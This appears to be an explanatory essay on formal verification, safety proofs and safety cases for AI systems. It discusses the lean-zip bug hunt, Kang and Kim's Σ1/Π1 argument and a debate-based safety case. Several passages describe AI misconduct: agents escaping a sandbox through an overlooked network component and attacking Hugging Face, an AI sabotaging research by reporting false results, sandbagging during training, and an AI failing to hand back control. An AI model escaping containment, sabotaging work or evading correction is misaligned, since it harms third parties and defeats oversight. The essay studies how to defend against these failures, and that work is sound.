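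Proponents accept that few engineers use formal methods today. They expect this to change because AIs will soon be both more dangerous attackers and better mathematicians. Better mathematics would help people find proofs, but not predict how much rain will fall. Tegmark and Omohundro also want methods for proving that the probability of a bad outcome is below some limit. For the reservoir, one could prove that the chance of an overflow is no greater than the chance that inflow ever exceeds 3 units a minute. People would still have to estimate the chance of such an inflow from weather records.

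### Networks too large for useful theorems

Even with a good specification and a good model, someone still has to find the proof. According to *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a neural network with a few billion parameters, small by current standards, is already far too large for formal tools to verify usefully. Gross and colleagues' compact proofs covered only tiny networks. Treating a network's numbers as exact doesn't help, because a theorem about exact numbers may be false of the network that actually runs. In the arithmetic most computers use, for example, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0 instead of 1.

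Tegmark and Omohundro mostly avoid this problem because they do not expect deployed systems to be neural networks. A network would learn how to do a task, then an AI would extract what the network learned and write it as ordinary code with a proof. They argue that networks are powerful because they are good at learning, and that other programs can run the learned method just as efficiently.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* doubts that ordinary code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. This disagreement depends on whether anyone can extract what a large network has learned. The evidence so far favours the critics, since researchers had not fully explained even the tiny networks in ARC's AlgZoo.

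People can also leave the network as it is and prove something about the software around it. A network could decide when to drain the reservoir, while a simple program overrides it whenever the level reaches 90. The same invariant holds however large the network is. Tegmark and Omohundro include this option when they suggest that even an inscrutable AI could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. This approach seems the most practical version of their plan, but it works only where a simple rule can tell a safe action from a harmful one.

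They also claim that proof is the only path to safety. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of its safety exists, it must be able to do harm in some way, and a powerful AI may find out how. This is right in principle, since a complete list of the states a safe machine can reach would be a proof. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so the only proof that a system is safe may be too long to write down.

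### A compression library with proofs

For ordinary software, AIs can already do much of what the plan requires. By April 2026 ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a library that compresses files, and proved much of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't see that the code was verified and give up looking for bugs. He then had Claude run automated tests on the library. In about 19 hours, 16 testing programs tried more than 105 million inputs.

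They found no memory faults in the code with proofs but found two faults elsewhere. One was in the part of the library that reads archive files, which had no proofs and could crash on a malformed archive. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The theorems describe what the library's functions do, assuming the runtime carries them out correctly. The world model therefore left out the runtime fault, even though the program was small and only processed files.

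This is still a good result for formal verification, because the proofs seem to have prevented the kinds of error they covered. The decompression theorem also shows how much depends on the specification. A program that just copied the data without compressing it would satisfy the theorem too.

### A theorem from alignment theory

AIs have also helped to prove theorems meant to advance the theory of AI safety. One concerns natural latents, which are, roughly, summaries that account for everything two sets of observations have in common and that someone could work out from either set alone. Some alignment researchers hope such summaries will explain why different minds form the same concepts. Under the theorem, if a summary that involves chance nearly meets both conditions, so does some summary without chance, whose total error is at most a constant C times as large.

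Two researchers thought they had proved this with C equal to 9, until colleagues found an invalid step. In 2026, after about a month of working with AI models, one of them obtained a Lean proof with C equal to 1,771. He admitted that he had not checked its internals very carefully. Others soon brought the constant below 7. The size of the constant matters a lot in practice. If the summary with chance has an error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 7 guarantees a summary without chance whose error is at most 0.07 bits, while a constant of 1,771 only guarantees an error of at most 17.7 bits.

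One reader read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, thought they were correct, and concluded that only Lean's kernel was left to trust. Another had written a separate formal version of the conjecture before the proof appeared. This second reader connected the two versions with a short piece of Lean, ran the Comparator tool, and said there was no longer any need to trust AI output. The reader still had to trust the checking software and their own formal statement, but neither came from the AI that wrote the proof.

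Reading the statement is not foolproof. Someone else used AI to extend the theorem to any number of sets of observations, looked over the formal statement and was happy with it. They noticed only later that the proof covered a weaker kind of latent than they had intended, and then added a proof for the stronger kind.

Even with the right statement, the theorem does not show that any particular AI is safe, because it is about probability distributions. To apply it to an AI, someone would need evidence that the AI's internal concepts are close to natural latents, and an argument that this makes its behaviour safer.

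### Waiting for a proof of safety

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three months later, OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, argue that in both cases a model proposed candidates, attacks in July and proofs in October, and a mechanical check showed which ones worked. The important difference was the kind of statement that people wanted to be true.

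A Σ1 statement ("sigma one") claims that at least one case passes a mechanical check, so one passing case proves it. A Π1 statement ("pi one") claims that every case passes, so one failing case refutes it.

| Statement | Kind | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| This program can break its safety rule | Σ1 | One input that makes it do so |
| This program can never break its safety rule | Π1 | A proof that covers every input |
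| This theorem has a proof | Σ1 | The proof |
| This theorem has no proof | Π1 | Another proof, usually from stronger axioms |

An attacker needs to find only one failure, so a defender has to rule out failure in every case, which tests can't do. There are more than 10^240 different 100-byte files, so the 105 million tests of the compression library tried almost none of the possible inputs.

A better AI does not remove this difficulty. Suppose an AI searches for attacks on a program and follows some rule for when to stop and declare the program safe. Kang and Kim prove that the AI will wrongly declare infinitely many unsafe programs safe, however good it and its rule are. If the AI made only finitely many mistakes, someone could list them and correct the answers, which would give a method that correctly sorts every program into safe or unsafe. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no such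 method exists. But infinitely many mistakes can be rare, and the theorem doesn't show how often the AI would be wrong about programs that people write.

It may still be possible to prove a particular program safe. The reservoir proof, for example, covers infinitely many minutes with a single invariant. The claim that a safety proof exists is Σ1, so an overseer who receives such a proof can confirm that claim with a finite check.

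An overseer who is still waiting for a proof could run two searches side by side, one for a safety proof and one for an attack. But for any given consistent set of axioms, some safe programs have no proof, and for those programs both searches would run forever. If every safe program had a proof, one of the searches would always succeed eventually, and together they would sort all programs into safe and unsafe, which Turing's result rules out. The overseer can't know in advance whether they are dealing with a safe program that has no proof, so they have to decide what to do if no proof arrives.

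Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system containing an AI agent so that it has a safety proof before deployment. This is sensible, because a simple design with an obvious invariant is much easier to prove safe than a complicated existing system.

The argument depends on several assumptions that an overseer may not share. One is that assurance means having a proof, so passing tests doesn't count, however many there are. But an overseer can still learn something when an AI searches for a proof or an attack and finds neither. Suppose the overseer starts with even odds that a system is safe, and that in a month the AI would find a proof for 30 per cent of safe systems and an attack on 80 per cent of unsafe ones. If it finds neither, the probability that the system is safe rises to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.10), or 78 per cent. That may be enough for a low-risk use, but it would be far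 too low if a stronger attacker could find what the overseer's AI missed.

Impossibility proofs based on Turing's theorem also treat programs as if they had unlimited memory. Kang and Kim accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, but reply that nobody could check all of a real computer's states anyway. This is reasonable, but it replaces a proof of impossibility with a claim about how much computation the check takes, which better methods can reduce. For a computer with limited memory, the problem is in PSPACE, so two perfect debaters could in theory lead a weak judge to the right answer.

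Finally, they assume that a program can recognise a violation after a finite number of steps. This holds for an escape from a sandbox, but not for an AI's failure to ever hand back control when asked, because however long people have waited, the AI might still hand it back later. Many harms to people are also hard for a program to recognise.

When a safety proof passes the check, the doubts about the checker, the axioms and the formal statement remain, as they do for any theorem. The checker is still a concern, since Kang and Kim report that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three further faults found by AI testing. A safety proof also adds a doubt that pure mathematics doesn't have, whether the model matches the deployed system. In July, OpenAI had tested the sandbox believing that agents could use one component only to download software packages, but the component could also send requests to other servers.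 A valid proof about the sandbox as OpenAI understood it would not have stopped the agents from escaping.

If the largest doubt is whether the model used in the proof matches the real machine, an overseer gains more from having people compare the two than from running another proof checker.

### Safety cases without a formal proof

Many claims about an AI's behaviour have no adequate formal version. A developer can still present a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company would use debate to train the AI to be honest and continue the training after deployment. The argument has four main claims, each needing a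 different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The AI has become good at debate | Strong results against capable opponents, and reason to think it did not hold back during training |
| An AI that is good at debate is mostly honest | Theory and experiments showing that honest arguments win, even against obfuscated arguments and with fallible judges |
| The AI does not become much less honest after deployment | Continued checks on its real work, including unusual tasks |
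| The setting can tolerate some errors | An analysis showing that a few false answers could not cause a disaster |

The debate theorems bear mainly on the claim that good debaters are honest, and they hold only under assumptions that experiments have not yet confirmed for real models and judges. The claim that some errors can be tolerated depends on the AI's job. An AI that answers 10,000 questions a month and is dishonest 0.1 per cent of the time will give about ten dishonest answers a month. That may be acceptable if colleagues repeat every important experiment, but not if a single dishonest answer could disable the company's security.

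The case fails if any of the four claims is false, so an overseer who is 90 per cent sure of each may be only 60 per cent sure of all four. There is also no kernel to check the argument, so people have to judge it, perhaps with help from AIs. A developer who rewrites a weak case until the reviewers accept it may only be learning which flaws they overlook.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before frontier training runs. A safety case written just before release would have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. But before training there is no finished model to test, so nobody can show that it is honest or has become good at debate. The developer would have to argue from the training method, results with earlier models and the security of the environment in which the new model will run. Engineers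 have the best chance of supplying a formal proof about the environment, because it is mostly ordinary software.
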